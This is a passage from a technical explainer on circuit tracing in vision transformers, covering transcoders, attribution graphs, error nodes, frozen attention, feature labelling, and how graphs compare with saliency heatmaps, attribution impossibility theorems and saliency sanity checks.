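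Ding and colleagues trained one transcoder for each of the 12 layers of CLIP and of DINOv2, a later version of DINO. Each transcoder has 49,152 features, and the top-k step keeps 1,024 of them for each token. That is about 2% of the features, but more than the 768 numbers in the token's own vector. *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) kept only 48 features per token, and *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues, 2026) kept 128 in two of its three variants. Keeping fewer features makes a graph easier to read but usually leaves more of the MLP's output unexplained.

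Training a separate transcoder for each layer has a drawback. Similar features often appear in several layers, so a graph can contain a long chain of nodes that all mean "green". Yang and colleagues frequently saw many near-duplicate visual features in their graphs. A cross-layer transcoder addresses this by letting a feature write to the MLP outputs of its own layer and all later ones. The reconstruction of the MLP output at layer $\ell$ is then

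$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

where $a^{\ell'}$ holds the activations of the features at layer $\ell'$. A single "green" feature in layer 2 can now do work that would otherwise need copies in layers 3, 4 and 5.

Ameisen and colleagues trained such transcoders with a different sparsity rule. A feature is active only if its value exceeds a learned threshold, and a penalty limits how many features are active at once. The penalty grows with a feature's activation and the size of its decoder vectors, then levels off.

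The extra connections require many more parameters. A 12-layer model needs 78 decoder matrices, compared with 12 for per-layer transcoders. With the settings Chatzoudis and colleagues used for CLIP, the encoders and decoders together have about 850 million weights, roughly ten times as many as the image encoder they describe. Ameisen and colleagues think the simpler graphs justify the extra parameters, but say that per-layer transcoders, or even plain MLP neurons, can give useful results.

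### Replacing the MLPs and adding error nodes

The replacement model substitutes the trained transcoders for the MLPs. Attention works as before, but every MLP output is now a sum of features. This model is only an approximation, and its errors can accumulate. Each transcoder was trained on the original model's activations, but here it receives activations that earlier transcoders have distorted. Ameisen and colleagues' largest replacement for an 18-layer language model predicted the same next token as the original in only about half of the cases they tested.

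To explain one particular output, researchers therefore correct the replacement model for the input in question. They run the original model on the image and record, for each layer and token, what the transcoder missed:

$$\varepsilon(x) = \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x)$$

Adding $\varepsilon$ back as a fixed vector restores the original MLP output exactly. Each of these vectors becomes an error node in the graph, with edges to later features and to the logit. The node has no incoming edges, because nothing in the graph explains where the error came from.

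Error nodes show how much the features fail to account for. Suppose roundness is important for recognizing an apple, but the transcoder never learned a "round" feature. The information about roundness would then reach the "apple" feature from an error node, and a reader could see that no learned feature accounted for much of the evidence for "apple".

With the errors added back, the corrected model gives exactly the same logits as the original for this image. This match is not evidence that the features are good, because the logits would still match if the transcoders had learned nothing useful and the error nodes carried almost everything.

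The errors are modest on average in the vision models tested so far. Ding and colleagues' transcoders explain 92% of the variance in the MLP outputs of CLIP and 98% in DINOv2. Chatzoudis and colleagues' cross-layer transcoders explain between 85% and 95% on average, depending on the version of CLIP, the images and the sparsity rule. In a version they examined layer by layer, the fit was worst in the later middle layers. Ding and colleagues' circuits have no error nodes, only features between the input and the logit, so a reader cannot see where the unexplained 8% of the variance in CLIP would have mattered.

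### Freezing attention and normalization

After this replacement, two parts of the transformer still make it hard to separate one feature's influence from another's. The first is attention. The output of an attention head for token $i$ is

$$o_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, W x_j$$

where $x_j$ is the vector at token $j$, $W$ combines the head's value and output matrices, and $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight. The weights themselves depend on the tokens, so a change to one token can alter both what the head moves and where it moves it from. Normalization causes a similar problem because it divides each token vector by a number that depends on the whole vector.

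Ameisen and colleagues make attention and normalization linear by running the original model once on an input and holding the attention weights and normalization denominators at the values from that run. Each head then multiplies token vectors by fixed numbers, and normalization only rescales them, so the effects of separate features add up. The only nonlinear step left is the rule that decides whether a feature is active.

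The resulting model is valid for one image. For a different photograph, researchers have to record new attention weights, denominators and errors.

### Computing the edges

An edge runs from a source node $s$ to a target node $t$ and states how much the source contributed to the target. For two features, the formula is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad w_{s \to t} = \frac{\partial h_t}{\partial a_s} = e_t^\top J_{s \to t}\, d_s$$

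Here $a_s$ is the activation of the source and $h_t$ is the pre-activation of the target, meaning its value before the activation function is applied. The derivative, taken in the frozen model, depends on the source's decoder vector $d_s$, the target's encoder vector $e_t$, and a matrix $J_{s \to t}$ that combines all the linear routes between them. One route is the residual stream, which carries a vector forward unchanged apart from rescaling. Others pass through attention heads, which can carry the vector to a different token. Routes through another feature do not count towards this edge because they appear in the graph as paths with several steps.

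The edge formula has the same form as input times gradient, but it is exact for the frozen model because everything between the two features is linear.

To see why, consider the vector that enters the target's transcoder. It is a sum of the patch embeddings (the vectors that the model makes from the patches before the first layer), the outputs of earlier features, the errors and some constant terms, after linear operations have carried each of them forward. The encoder vector then forms a weighted sum of the entries, which is linear too. The pre-activation therefore splits into separate terms:

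$$h_t = \sum_{s} a_s\, w_{s \to t} \;+\; \sum_{p} A_{p \to t} \;+\; \sum_{\varepsilon} A_{\varepsilon \to t} \;+\; \beta_t$$

The first sum covers earlier features, the second covers patch embeddings and the third covers error nodes. The last term, $\beta_t$, collects the biases, which are learned constants.

Consider a photograph of a green apple. "Green" and "round" are features at a patch on the fruit, and "apple" is a later feature at the class token. "Green" has an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.5 to "apple", while "round" has an activation of 3 and a weight of 1. If the biases, errors and all other contributions are zero, then

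$$h_{\text{apple}} = 2 \times 0.5 + 3 \times 1 = 4$$

The feature is active, so its activation is also 4. If its weight to the "Granny Smith" logit is 0.8, it contributes $4 \times 0.8 = 3.2$ to that logit.

The graph also predicts the effect of removing a feature. Without "round", the pre-activation of "apple" would fall from 4 to 1 and its contribution to the logit from 3.2 to 0.8, so the logit would drop by 2.4.

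This prediction assumes that "apple" remains active. If "apple" had an activation threshold of 1.5, removing "round" would switch it off, and the logit would drop by the full 3.2. With a top-k rule, "apple" could also lose its place to another feature. Ameisen and colleagues compare the corrected model to a linear approximation of a curve, which is accurate near one point and less accurate further away. Removing a feature entirely can move the model far from that point.

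Studies differ in how they calculate the weights. In their appendix, Ding and colleagues simplify the weight to the dot product of the decoder and encoder vectors, $d_s \cdot e_t$. This is simple and has the advantage of giving the same weight for every image. But it covers only the direct route through the residual stream and leaves out attention, which the class token depends on. Such an edge shows that one feature writes in a direction that another responds to, but not that attention carried the information between their tokens.

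### Pruning

A complete graph is too large to read. In the language models that Ameisen and colleagues studied, around a hundred features were active at each token, and even short prompts could produce millions of edges. They therefore keep only the nodes and edges that most influence the output, either directly or through longer paths. Their default settings remove about 90% of the nodes while reducing the share of the behaviour that the graph explains by 20%.

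Yang and colleagues similarly add nodes until these account for 80% of the total influence and edges until these account for 98%, with a limit of 7,500 features. The final graphs usually have fewer than 2,000 features. Ding and colleagues' circuits are smaller, with an average of 162 features per image and a range of 16 to 643.

Pruning also changes what a reader can conclude from a graph. If a threshold removed the edge from "green", the edges into "apple" would add up to 3 instead of 4. A missing edge is easy to notice in an example this small, but in a real graph, pruning may remove hundreds of weak edges that together contribute as much as the few strong ones that remain.

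### Hundreds of tokens

The main difficulty in adapting this procedure to images is the number of tokens. Researchers usually study language models on short texts, but a standard vision transformer uses 197 tokens for every image. In a graph that keeps tokens separate, a feature needs one node for each token on which it is active, so a green apple that covers 40 patches could produce 40 "green" nodes. Each pair of features also has almost 39,000 possible token pairs.

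*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* averages each feature's activation over all tokens, so that a feature such as "green" becomes a single node in each layer. The justification is that many tokens in an image contain similar features, so most of the interactions between them are redundant.

Averaging also makes the calculation about 200 times faster, reducing it to a few seconds per image. A direct calculation needs a separate backward pass for every combination of token and target feature. If only the total over all tokens is needed, the software can add up the terms first and run one backward pass per target feature.

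The drawback is that the graph no longer shows where in the image each feature is active. Its "green" and "round" nodes would look the same whether both features were active on an apple or "green" was active on a leaf and "round" on a plate. The study notes that some interactions between tokens may be important, particularly those involving the class token, and leaves them to future work.

### Four designs for vision

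Researchers have made different compromises between detail and size. The table lists four designs in order of publication.

| Design | Model | What the nodes are | What the links connect | Image tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, 2025 | A supervised vision transformer, CLIP and DINOv2 | Sparse autoencoder features and error nodes | Adjacent layers | Averaged |
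| Yang and colleagues, February 2026 | The language decoder of Gemma 3 | Per-layer transcoder features, error nodes and token embeddings | Earlier nodes to later ones | Separate |
| Chatzoudis and colleagues, April 2026 | CLIP | Whole layers | Each layer to itself and later layers | Averaged, with the class token scored separately |
| Ding and colleagues, October 2026 | CLIP and DINOv2 | Per-layer transcoder features | Earlier layers to later ones | Averaged |

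The residual replacement model uses sparse autoencoder features from the residual stream after each layer, rather than transcoders, and links features in neighbouring layers. All information has to pass through the residual stream, so nothing can bypass the nodes. However, the edges hide everything that attention and the MLP do within a layer. According to the study, the method captures the roles of these modules only indirectly.

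Its edges measure something slightly different as well. The importance of an edge from an upstream feature $u$ to a downstream feature $d$ is

$$I(u \to d) = \frac{\partial m}{\partial d} \cdot \frac{\partial d}{\partial u} \cdot (u - u')$$

where $u'$ is the feature's median activation across the dataset and $m$ is the logit of the target class minus the average logit of all classes. The subtraction in $m$ means that a feature does not count as important if it raises every class equally. In the apple example, if the average logit stays constant and the median activation of "round" is zero, the edge from "round" to "apple" has an importance of $0.8 \times 1 \times 3 = 2.4$, which is the predicted drop in the logit. If the median is 1, the importance is 1.6. The edge formula of Ameisen and colleagues gives 3 in both cases, because it measures the contribution to "apple" and not to the logit.

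To find a circuit, the method selects the most important features in the last layer and then works backwards. In each earlier layer, it selects the features with the strongest edges to those already selected. With three features per layer, the circuit fits in one diagram. The target $m$ can also be a feature's activation, for example to find out how the model detects a curve.

These edges are gradients through attention and other nonlinear operations, so they have the same noise that makes saliency maps speckled. To reduce it, the study uses an existing correction called LibraGrad, which removes some paths from the backward pass and rescales others. The corrected contributions and a bias term add up to the model's output, but the main analysis omits the bias term, so the reported contributions leave out part of that total. The correction made the circuits up to 1.6 times more faithful, according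 to the study's own measure.

Ding and colleagues use transcoders but summarize the edges with a score called MassFlow. The logit starts with a score of 1. Each node then divides its score among the nodes that fed it, in proportion to their edges:

$$\mathrm{MF}(s) = \sum_{t} \frac{A_{s \to t}}{\sum_{s'} A_{s' \to t}}\, \mathrm{MF}(t)$$

The sums include only positive edges. Suppose the logit receives 3.2 from the "apple" feature and 0.8 from the "stem" feature. "Apple" gets a score of 0.8 and "stem" gets 0.2. "Apple" then passes a quarter of its score to "green" and three quarters to "round", which gives them 0.2 and 0.6.

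This is close to layer-wise relevance propagation. The scores of all four features add up to 1.8 because each layer redistributes the same credit. MassFlow is therefore useful for comparing features but does not divide the logit into parts. It also ignores evidence against the class. If a "red" feature had an edge of −2 to "apple", the pre-activation would fall from 4 to 2, but the scores of "green" and "round" would stay the same as long as the logit's other inputs shrank in proportion.

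Tracing also requires an output to start from, which not every vision model has. For CLIP, Ding and colleagues use the similarity between the image and the text of a concept such as "angry". DINOv2 has no text component, so they use the similarity between the image and the average representation of other images of the same concept. They also tried a target built from the transcoder features associated with the concept.

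Chatzoudis and colleagues stop short of a graph of features. They add together everything that the features of one layer write to a later layer, and measure how much of the reconstruction this explains. If layer $i$ contributes the vector $c_{i \to j}$ to the reconstruction $\hat{y}_j$, its score for one token is

$$C_{i \to j} = \frac{\langle c_{i \to j},\, \hat{y}_j \rangle}{\|\hat{y}_j\|^2}$$

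which they then average over tokens and images. For example, if two layers contribute $(3, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, the reconstruction is $(4, 0)$ and the scores are 0.75 and 0.25. A negative score means that a layer works against the total. Scores of this kind can show that layer 3 was important for the final representation, but not whether it supplied a colour or a shape. To give some indication, the researchers look up training images with similar feature activations at each layer. They leave a full circuit analysis, including attention, to future work.

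Yang and colleagues stay closest to the original procedure, but they trace a different part of the system. They study Gemma 3, Google's open vision-language model, which gives text answers to questions about images. Its image encoder divides the picture into 4,096 patches and condenses them into 256 image tokens, which a 34-layer decoder then processes together with the words. The attribution graphs cover only the decoder and treat the image tokens as given. They can show how the model used the information that a picture contains a hand, but not how the encoder recognized the hand or where it lost a detail.

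### What frozen attention leaves out

A graph with frozen attention does not explain the attention weights that all of its edges depend on. Ameisen and colleagues say that their graphs account for what information moves between tokens, but not why. In one of their examples, a language model completes the acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group" after the letter N, and the word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. They suspect that the word mainly affected where the model attended, which the method does not capture.

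In the apple example, "apple" is at the class token, so it receives "green" and "round" through attention. Suppose one head gives their patch an attention weight of 0.4, which the graph treats as a constant. But the class token may have attended to the patch partly because it contained something round. If removing "round" also reduced the attention weight to 0.2, then "green" would contribute 0.5 to "apple" instead of 1, and the logit would drop by 2.8 instead of the 2.4 the graph predicts.

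This limitation could be serious in a vision transformer, because every edge from a patch to the class token depends on unexplained attention weights. Attention rollout does not explain these weights either. But an attribution graph includes the value vectors, so it can distinguish a patch that received a lot of attention from one that supplied a lot of information.

The same gap exists in work on language models. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), whose software library *CLT-Forge* builds attribution graphs for these models, also freeze attention and describe explaining it as an important next step.

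### Naming the features

Training numbers the features but doesn't name them, so for the residual replacement model, researchers labelled 200 features in each layer of three models by hand, about 6,600 in total. In the early layers, they had to look at patches as well as whole images, because a feature there is often active on a single patch and the whole image gives little idea of what it detects. They cross-checked one another's labels, but acknowledge that labelling is subjective and that they may have missed subtle concepts.

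A person can read the word on which a feature is active, but an image token in the decoder is only a vector. To see what an image token represents, Yang and colleagues apply attention rollout to the last layers of the image encoder and display the result as a heatmap. Human experts use these heatmaps to name features and group similar ones. The researchers say the heatmaps are sometimes hard to read and fail to mark the relevant region. The labels in these graphs therefore share some of attention rollout's weaknesses.

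They also found that general example images were often not enough. For a graph about a sea otter, they added 30 sea otter pictures, which made the features much easier to interpret. However, the added pictures can bias the labels. Someone who sees a feature respond to many otters may name it "sea otter", even if it responds to wet fur in general.

Ding and colleagues use GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, to name features automatically. The model lists words for what is visible in a set of icons, then checks each icon for each word. The researchers correlate each feature's activation across the icons with the presence of each word. To label a feature in a particular icon, they take the words GPT-5-nano found there and keep up to ten that correlate best with the feature. For example, a feature that responds to both red things and circles gets the label "red" in an icon that contains something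 red but no circle.

The final filter makes the labels tidier, but it also biases them somewhat toward plausible ones. Suppose a feature for fire responds by mistake to an orange scarf. GPT-5-nano finds no fire in the icon, so the feature cannot be labelled "fire", even though the model may have mistaken the scarf for fire. The graph might show "orange" instead, which would look sensible and hide the error. Similarly, a feature that responds to something the annotator overlooked can only be labelled as something else.

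Ding and colleagues checked some of the labels with people. Among 319 labels on which most annotators agreed, the automatic process assigned the same category, such as "object" or "text", 84.6% of the time. This supports the categories, but it does not test whether the features respond to what their labels describe.

### What a graph costs

Most of the computation happens before the first graph is built. The following figures are hard to compare directly because the models and graphics processors (GPUs) differ.

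| Study | Training the dictionaries | Computing the graphs | Naming the features |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* | 12 to 14 hours per model on one RTX 3090 | A few seconds per image | 6,600 features by hand |
| Ding and colleagues | About 80 GPU-hours for two models | About 240 GPU-hours for all analyses, including ablations | Automatic, with human checks on a sample |
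| Yang and colleagues | About 60 hours on eight H100s | 20 minutes per graph on one H100 | 20 GPU-hours to collect examples for about 1,000 features, plus expert labelling |

Using cross-layer transcoders increases the compute and storage needed for training. Draye and colleagues trained one for a language model with one billion parameters in 17 hours on eight H100s. Storing the training activations would have taken about 20 terabytes, but the researchers compressed them to about 4 terabytes, with some loss of precision.

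Researchers can reuse the trained dictionaries and feature names for any number of images, so the average work per image falls as they make more graphs. But they usually have to train new dictionaries and name the features again for a new vision model.

Someone has to group the nodes of every new graph, so the human work grows with the number of images. Yang and colleagues grouped the nodes by hand because they consider human-annotated circuits the most accurate, but they say the effort makes quantitative evaluation difficult.

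## What does an attribution graph say that a heatmap does not?

As its main worked example, *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* traces how a supervised vision transformer classifies a photograph of a Granny Smith apple, keeping the three most important features in each layer. From layer 0 to layer 5, the circuit consists mainly of features for the colour green. Detectors for round shapes appear in layer 6, and more specific ones for round fruit appear by layer 8. In layer 9, a feature appears that combines the colour with the shape and is active only for Granny Smiths. It persists to the final layer, where it dominates the classification.

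A heatmap of the same photograph would probably be bright over the apple, but as with the woodpecker's head, it would not show whether the colour or the shape mattered. *Signal or noise?* describes a similar ambiguity in heatmaps for heart recordings, where highlighting on a T-wave (one of the bumps in each heartbeat) could refer to the wave's height, its shape or the length of an interval that ends with it.

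The Granny Smith circuit covers only one image. It matches what the researchers expected, which makes it plausible but is not evidence that it is faithful. Many strong edges in these circuits join features that point in nearly the same direction, so a chain of "green" nodes mostly shows the residual stream carrying information about green forward. Edges where the meaning changes are more informative, as when colour and shape combine in layer 9.

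The study's curve circuit has more edges of this kind. It explains a feature in layer 3 that responds to the upper half of a curve. Colour-contrast features in layer 0 feed a line detector in layer 1, and line detectors feed a curve detector in layer 2. Curve and line detectors together activate the layer 3 feature. Earlier research found similar steps in InceptionV1, which is some evidence that the circuit is not just a product of the method. The "curve" labels also have independent support. When the researchers measured how the curve detectors respond to curves at different angles, each detector preferred a particular angle, and together they covered the full range.

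Heatmaps can also explain single features. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, made heatmaps for features in CLIP and found that the patches where a feature is active are often not the patches that cause it to activate. For the curve detector, such a map could locate the curve but would not show that the model built it from lines.

### Fire, anger and the written word

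Abstract concepts are a harder case, since "angry" has no appearance of its own. Ding and colleagues traced circuits for 3,000 icons. In their main example, the icon shows flames and a pinkish face, and the circuit runs through features for fire and a face to "angry". A heatmap might highlight the flames, but it would not show whether the model treated them as fire or as a patch of warm colour.

The icons were pictures without the concept's name, images made up mostly of the written name, or images with both. Ding and colleagues grouped the paths through the circuits by the types of feature along them. For images of written words, CLIP had a distinct group of paths that began with colours and strokes and ended with features for text. One path to "bang" went from "black" and "stroke" through "cartoon" and "bright" to "font". These text paths were much weaker in DINOv2, which was trained on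 images without captions. If an icon spells "NEWS", heatmaps for both models could be bright over the letters even if only CLIP processes them as text.

Some of the contrast between icons with and without writing comes from the labelling, because a feature can only receive a label that GPT-5-nano found in that icon. The difference between CLIP and DINOv2 is stronger evidence of a separate route, because the researchers used the same icon annotations for both.

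Most circuits were less tidy than the one for "angry". Features for colours, shapes and other simple properties received the largest share of the credit in every layer, and many paths contained little else. Along some paths, the features' similarity in meaning to the target peaked early, or fell and then recovered, instead of rising steadily.

To check whether the concepts in the circuits made sense, Ding and colleagues asked people to judge 300 links between a high-scoring concept and its target, along with 75 controls that had the wrong target. Three people judged each link without knowing which were controls. The percentages below cover the links on which a majority agreed.

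| Relation to the target | Real links | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Any specific relation | 74.6% | 22.9% |
| Names the target or a type of it | 21.3% | Not given |
| A cue from the same thing, event or situation | 45.6% | Not given |
| Represents it by convention or comparison | 7.7% | Not given |

The gap between 74.6% and 22.9% shows that the concepts suit their targets. But people design icons to convey a particular idea, so almost anything visible in an "angry" icon is likely to fit "angry" better than a randomly chosen target. A stricter control would use concepts that are visible in the same icon but have low scores in the circuit. Without that control, the result is better evidence that the graphs are plausible than that they are faithful.

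Ding and colleagues also compared each concept's importance in the circuits with how strongly it was associated with the target in image captions used for training. The average rank correlation was about 0.07. They conclude that the circuits do not simply reflect the captions. However, noisy labels or noisy importance scores could also produce a low correlation.

Some nodes in an attribution graph represent things that are not in the image. In Gemma 3, Yang and colleagues found that a picture of Mars with no shuttle in it activated a feature for space shuttles. For an image of the sum "1 + 2", they found features for the visual form of "3". A heatmap can only divide importance among the regions of the picture, so it cannot show concepts that the model represents but the picture does not contain. However, Yang and colleagues say it is difficult to tell whether features like "3" help with a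 calculation or only represent its result.

### Two models with the same heatmap

A small constructed example shows exactly what a graph can add. Suppose an image has two patches, and the model receives two numbers for each, its greenness $g$ and its roundness $r$. Patch 1 shows a green apple, with $g_1 = r_1 = 1$. Patch 2 shows a black cloth, with $g_2 = r_2 = 0$. Two models compute the logit for "apple" as follows:

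$$S_A = 2(g_1 + g_2), \qquad S_B = 2(r_1 + r_2)$$

Both give a logit of 2, and their heatmaps are also identical:

| Method | Model A, patches 1 and 2 | Model B, patches 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, largest absolute value | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Input times gradient | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of zero | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Grad-CAM, with greenness and roundness as channels | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |

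Attention rollout would also match if the two models had the same attention weights. But model A's graph has an edge of 2 from "green" to the logit, while model B's has an edge of 2 from "round". If a red apple replaces the green one, so that $g_1 = 0$, model A's logit falls to 0 and model B's stays at 2. For a flat green leaf, the results are reversed.

Grad-CAM's channel weights distinguish these models, because they are 2 and 0 for model A, and 0 and 2 for model B. The difference disappears only when Grad-CAM adds the channels together to get one score per patch.

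The models in a second pair differ only in how they compute the logit. Model C adds greenness and roundness to form an "apple" feature, $a = g + r$, and outputs $2a$. Model D outputs $2g + 2r$ directly. Both give the same logit for every image, so no experiment on their inputs can distinguish them. But only model C's graph has an "apple" node, and removing that node would reduce the logit to zero.

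Plain gradients and integrated gradients give models C and D identical heatmaps on every image. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property implementation invariance and consider it a requirement for a good method. They argue that attribution means assigning credit to inputs, and that training might produce either version depending on its random starting point. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) states that attributions must therefore ignore every aspect of the implementation, including the architecture. A heatmap that meets this requirement cannot explain how the model works inside, whereas a graph can, although some of what it shows may be due to chance in one training run.

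Grad-CAM and attention rollout use values from inside the model, so their heatmaps can differ between two models that always give the same output. Both methods still reduce those values to one score per region.

### A heatmap for each concept

Concept relevance propagation, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2022, keeps the channels separate. It starts with ordinary layer-wise relevance propagation. At a chosen layer, it keeps the relevance of one channel, sets the relevance of the others to zero and continues down to the pixels:

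$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\, \delta_j\, R_j$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is what unit $i$ contributed to unit $j$, $z_j$ is the total that unit $j$ received, and $R_j$ is the relevance of unit $j$. The factor $\delta_j$ is 1 for units in the chosen channel and 0 for the others in that layer. If the "fur" channel has a relevance of 6 and the "eye" channel has 2, the fur map distributes 6 over the image and the eye map distributes 2. In the constructed example, model A would get a map for greenness and an empty one for roundness, and model B would get the opposite.

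Separate maps can also reveal evidence that cancels out in a single heatmap. In VGG-16, Achtibat and colleagues found several channels that looked redundant because they responded to similar images of buttons and keys, but the model used them differently. For the class "remote control", the channels for round buttons counted as positive evidence and a channel for typical keyboard keys counted as negative. For "laptop", the signs were nearly reversed.

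The method can also show how concepts depend on one another. Achtibat and colleagues traced "animal on branch" to channels for wood and feathers and drew the result as a graph. Each edge showed how much relevance a lower channel received, and each node had its own heatmap and example images. This was about three years before Ameisen and colleagues introduced attribution graphs for language models. *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations* (2022) soon extended the heatmaps to models that outline or locate objects.

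Earlier explanations therefore already connected visual concepts. Attribution graphs differ mainly in using learned features instead of channels, which often have several meanings. Achtibat and colleagues treat single channels as concepts in most of their experiments but acknowledge that a concept may be spread over several channels. Some attribution graphs also include error nodes, which represent what the learned features miss. For example, the residual replacement model's circuit for a feature that detects the left side of an object has an error node in layer 2.

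### Location in attribution graphs

The heatmaps from concept relevance propagation show where each concept is, unlike graphs that average features over the image, such as those of the residual replacement model and Ding and colleagues. Swapping the apple and the cloth in the constructed example would change the input-times-gradient heatmap from (2, 0) to (0, 2), but would not change a graph with averaged features.

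Yang and colleagues keep the image tokens separate but depend on attention rollout to interpret them. Unlike Abnar and Zuidema's original, their version covers only the last few layers of the encoder, and in each of these it averages only the heads whose attention is most concentrated. The heatmap therefore leaves out the mixing that took place in earlier layers. Selecting concentrated heads probably makes the maps easier to read, but it excludes heads that gather information from many places.

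The published formula also multiplies the attention matrices in the opposite order from the original method. In the earlier example with a class token and two patches, the correct order gave scores of $[0.5, 0.25, 0.25]$ for the class token. The reversed order gives $[0.5, 0, 0.5]$ and loses the first patch's contribution. This may only be a notation error, since the software could use the correct order.

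The edge calculation does not use these heatmaps, so a wrong heatmap may give a node the wrong name without changing its numerical contribution. However, most readers need the names for the graph to work as an explanation.

### The impossibility theorems

Some heatmaps have a further limitation that better names or finer detail would not remove. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies whether importance scores can show how a model would respond if part of the input changed. Its main theorem applies to methods that have both completeness and linearity. Completeness means that the scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. Linearity here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input's score depends only on that input's function.

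Integrated gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, which averages over the orders in which inputs could change. The theorem does not cover the plain gradient, nor does it cover Grad-CAM or attention rollout, whose scores do not generally add up to a difference between two outputs.

A model with one input is enough to show the problem. Consider two functions with a baseline of 0 and an actual input of 2:

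$$f_1(x) = \frac{x}{2}, \qquad f_2(x) = \min(2x,\; 3 - x)$$

Both functions go from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, so any complete method gives the input a score of 1. But increasing the input slightly from 2 raises $f_1$ and lowers $f_2$. The scores are the same because they depend on the total change from the baseline, not on how the function changes near the input. Linearity extends the same construction to one pixel among many.

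The theorem relies on two assumptions. First, the input can vary around its current value, and the baseline lies at least partly outside the range of changes in question, as a black baseline image usually does. Second, the class of possible models is rich enough to include, for any behaviour the user wants to detect near the input, models that behave this way there and follow simple piecewise-linear functions elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this second condition, but linear models, on which most attribution methods work correctly, do not.

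Suppose a hospital wants to use the scores to decide whether a model responds to a watermark on an X-ray. Sensitivity is the probability of detecting the response when it exists, and specificity is the probability of clearing the model when it does not. Bilodeau and colleagues take the worst case over all models in the class for both, and prove that any rule based only on the scores satisfies

$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

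A rule that guarantees 90% sensitivity can therefore guarantee at most 10% specificity. The hospital could do equally well by flagging 90% of models at random. Increasing the value of a pixel with a positive score may not raise the logit, and the model may still use a pixel with a score of zero.

This is a worst-case result, and the scores could be more reliable for trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this with small convolutional networks that classify handwritten digits, clothing and everyday objects. They changed individual pixels by up to 10% of their range and checked whether the scores predicted the effect. Integrated gradients, SHAP, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad all did little better than random guessing. People usually interpret heatmaps by region, so single pixels are a harder test than many practical uses, although the theorem also extends to groups of inputs.

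Unlike integrated gradients, the plain gradient is guaranteed to show whether the output is sensitive to sufficiently small changes in an input. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the model directly. They estimate that about 20,000 evaluations would be enough to check ten watermark pixels with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms, if there is a known limit on how quickly the model's output can change.

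### Do graph edges have the same problem?

Bilodeau and colleagues do not discuss attribution graphs, so applying their result to edges is an inference. Edges also have a form of completeness, because in the frozen model the edges into a node add up to its pre-activation, apart from the constant terms.

But the frozen model is linear between features, so it does not meet the theorem's second assumption. If an edge from "round" to "apple" is 3, doubling "round" adds 3 to the pre-activation of "apple", as long as no feature in between switches on or off. The problem therefore does not seem to affect edges within the frozen model.

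The original model is different because its attention weights can change. Suppose the class token divides its attention equally between a leaf and an apple. The leaf would contribute 6 to the "apple" feature if it received all the attention, and the apple would contribute the activation of "round", which is 1. The pre-activation is

$$0.5 \times 6 + 0.5 \times 1 = 3.5$$

and the edge from "round" is 0.5. If "round" doubles to 2, the graph predicts an increase to 4. But suppose the stronger feature also draws attention towards the apple, so that the weights become 0.25 and 0.75. The original model then gives

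$$0.25 \times 6 + 0.75 \times 2 = 3$$

Strengthening "round" lowers the target even though its edge is positive. Inferring the direction of the effect from the edge's sign is therefore the same mistake that Bilodeau and colleagues warn about, though here the cause is frozen attention rather than a distant baseline. The residual replacement model avoids this cause because its edges use gradients through attention, but like other gradients, these are most reliable for small changes.

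Even in a fully linear graph, a strong edge can come from a property unrelated to the class. *Explainable AI needs formalization* reviews proofs that gradients, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation can all give importance to suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the answer but help the model cancel out noise. Suppose a "green" feature measures greenness plus the strength of the lighting, and the model subtracts a separate "bright light" feature to correct for this. The "bright light" feature would have a strong negative edge to "apple", even if apples were equally common in bright and dim photographs. The edge would be faithful, because the model uses the lighting, but a reader could wrongly conclude that the model had learned to associate apples with dim light.

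## Do the explanations depend on what the model has learned?

A saliency map can look a lot like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces the outlines in a photograph without using a classifier or training data. Someone who mistook the outline of a dog for an explanation might conclude that the classifier had relied on the dog. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests to catch explanations that don't depend on what the model has learned. Both compare the heatmap for a trained model with the heatmap for a model that has not learned the same things. If the two heatmaps look alike, they reveal little about what the trained model learned.

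### Random weights and shuffled labels

The first test replaces the learned weights with random numbers. Adebayo and colleagues started with the layer that produces the logits and worked back towards the pixels, recomputing the heatmaps after every step. In a variant, they randomized a single layer and kept the others intact. They randomized their largest model, an Inception v3 trained on ImageNet photographs, in 17 steps. They also tested small networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST).

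The second test shuffles the training labels, so that a picture of a 3 may carry the label 7. A network can still memorize the shuffled labels, and the researchers trained each network until it predicted more than 95% of them correctly. On new images, these networks did no better than guessing. If a heatmap is the same for such a network as for one trained on the correct labels, it cannot depend on how images relate to their correct labels.

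Adebayo and colleagues measured the similarity between heatmaps using rank correlation, which compares how two maps order the pixels. They computed it on both signed and absolute values. For the photographs, they also used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares brightness and pattern within small patches, and a measure that compares edge directions.

| Method | Effect of randomizing the weights | Result |
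|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | The map changed | Passed |
| Grad-CAM | The map changed | Passed |
| Guided backpropagation | No change, however many layers were random | Failed |
| Guided Grad-CAM | No change, however many layers were random | Failed |
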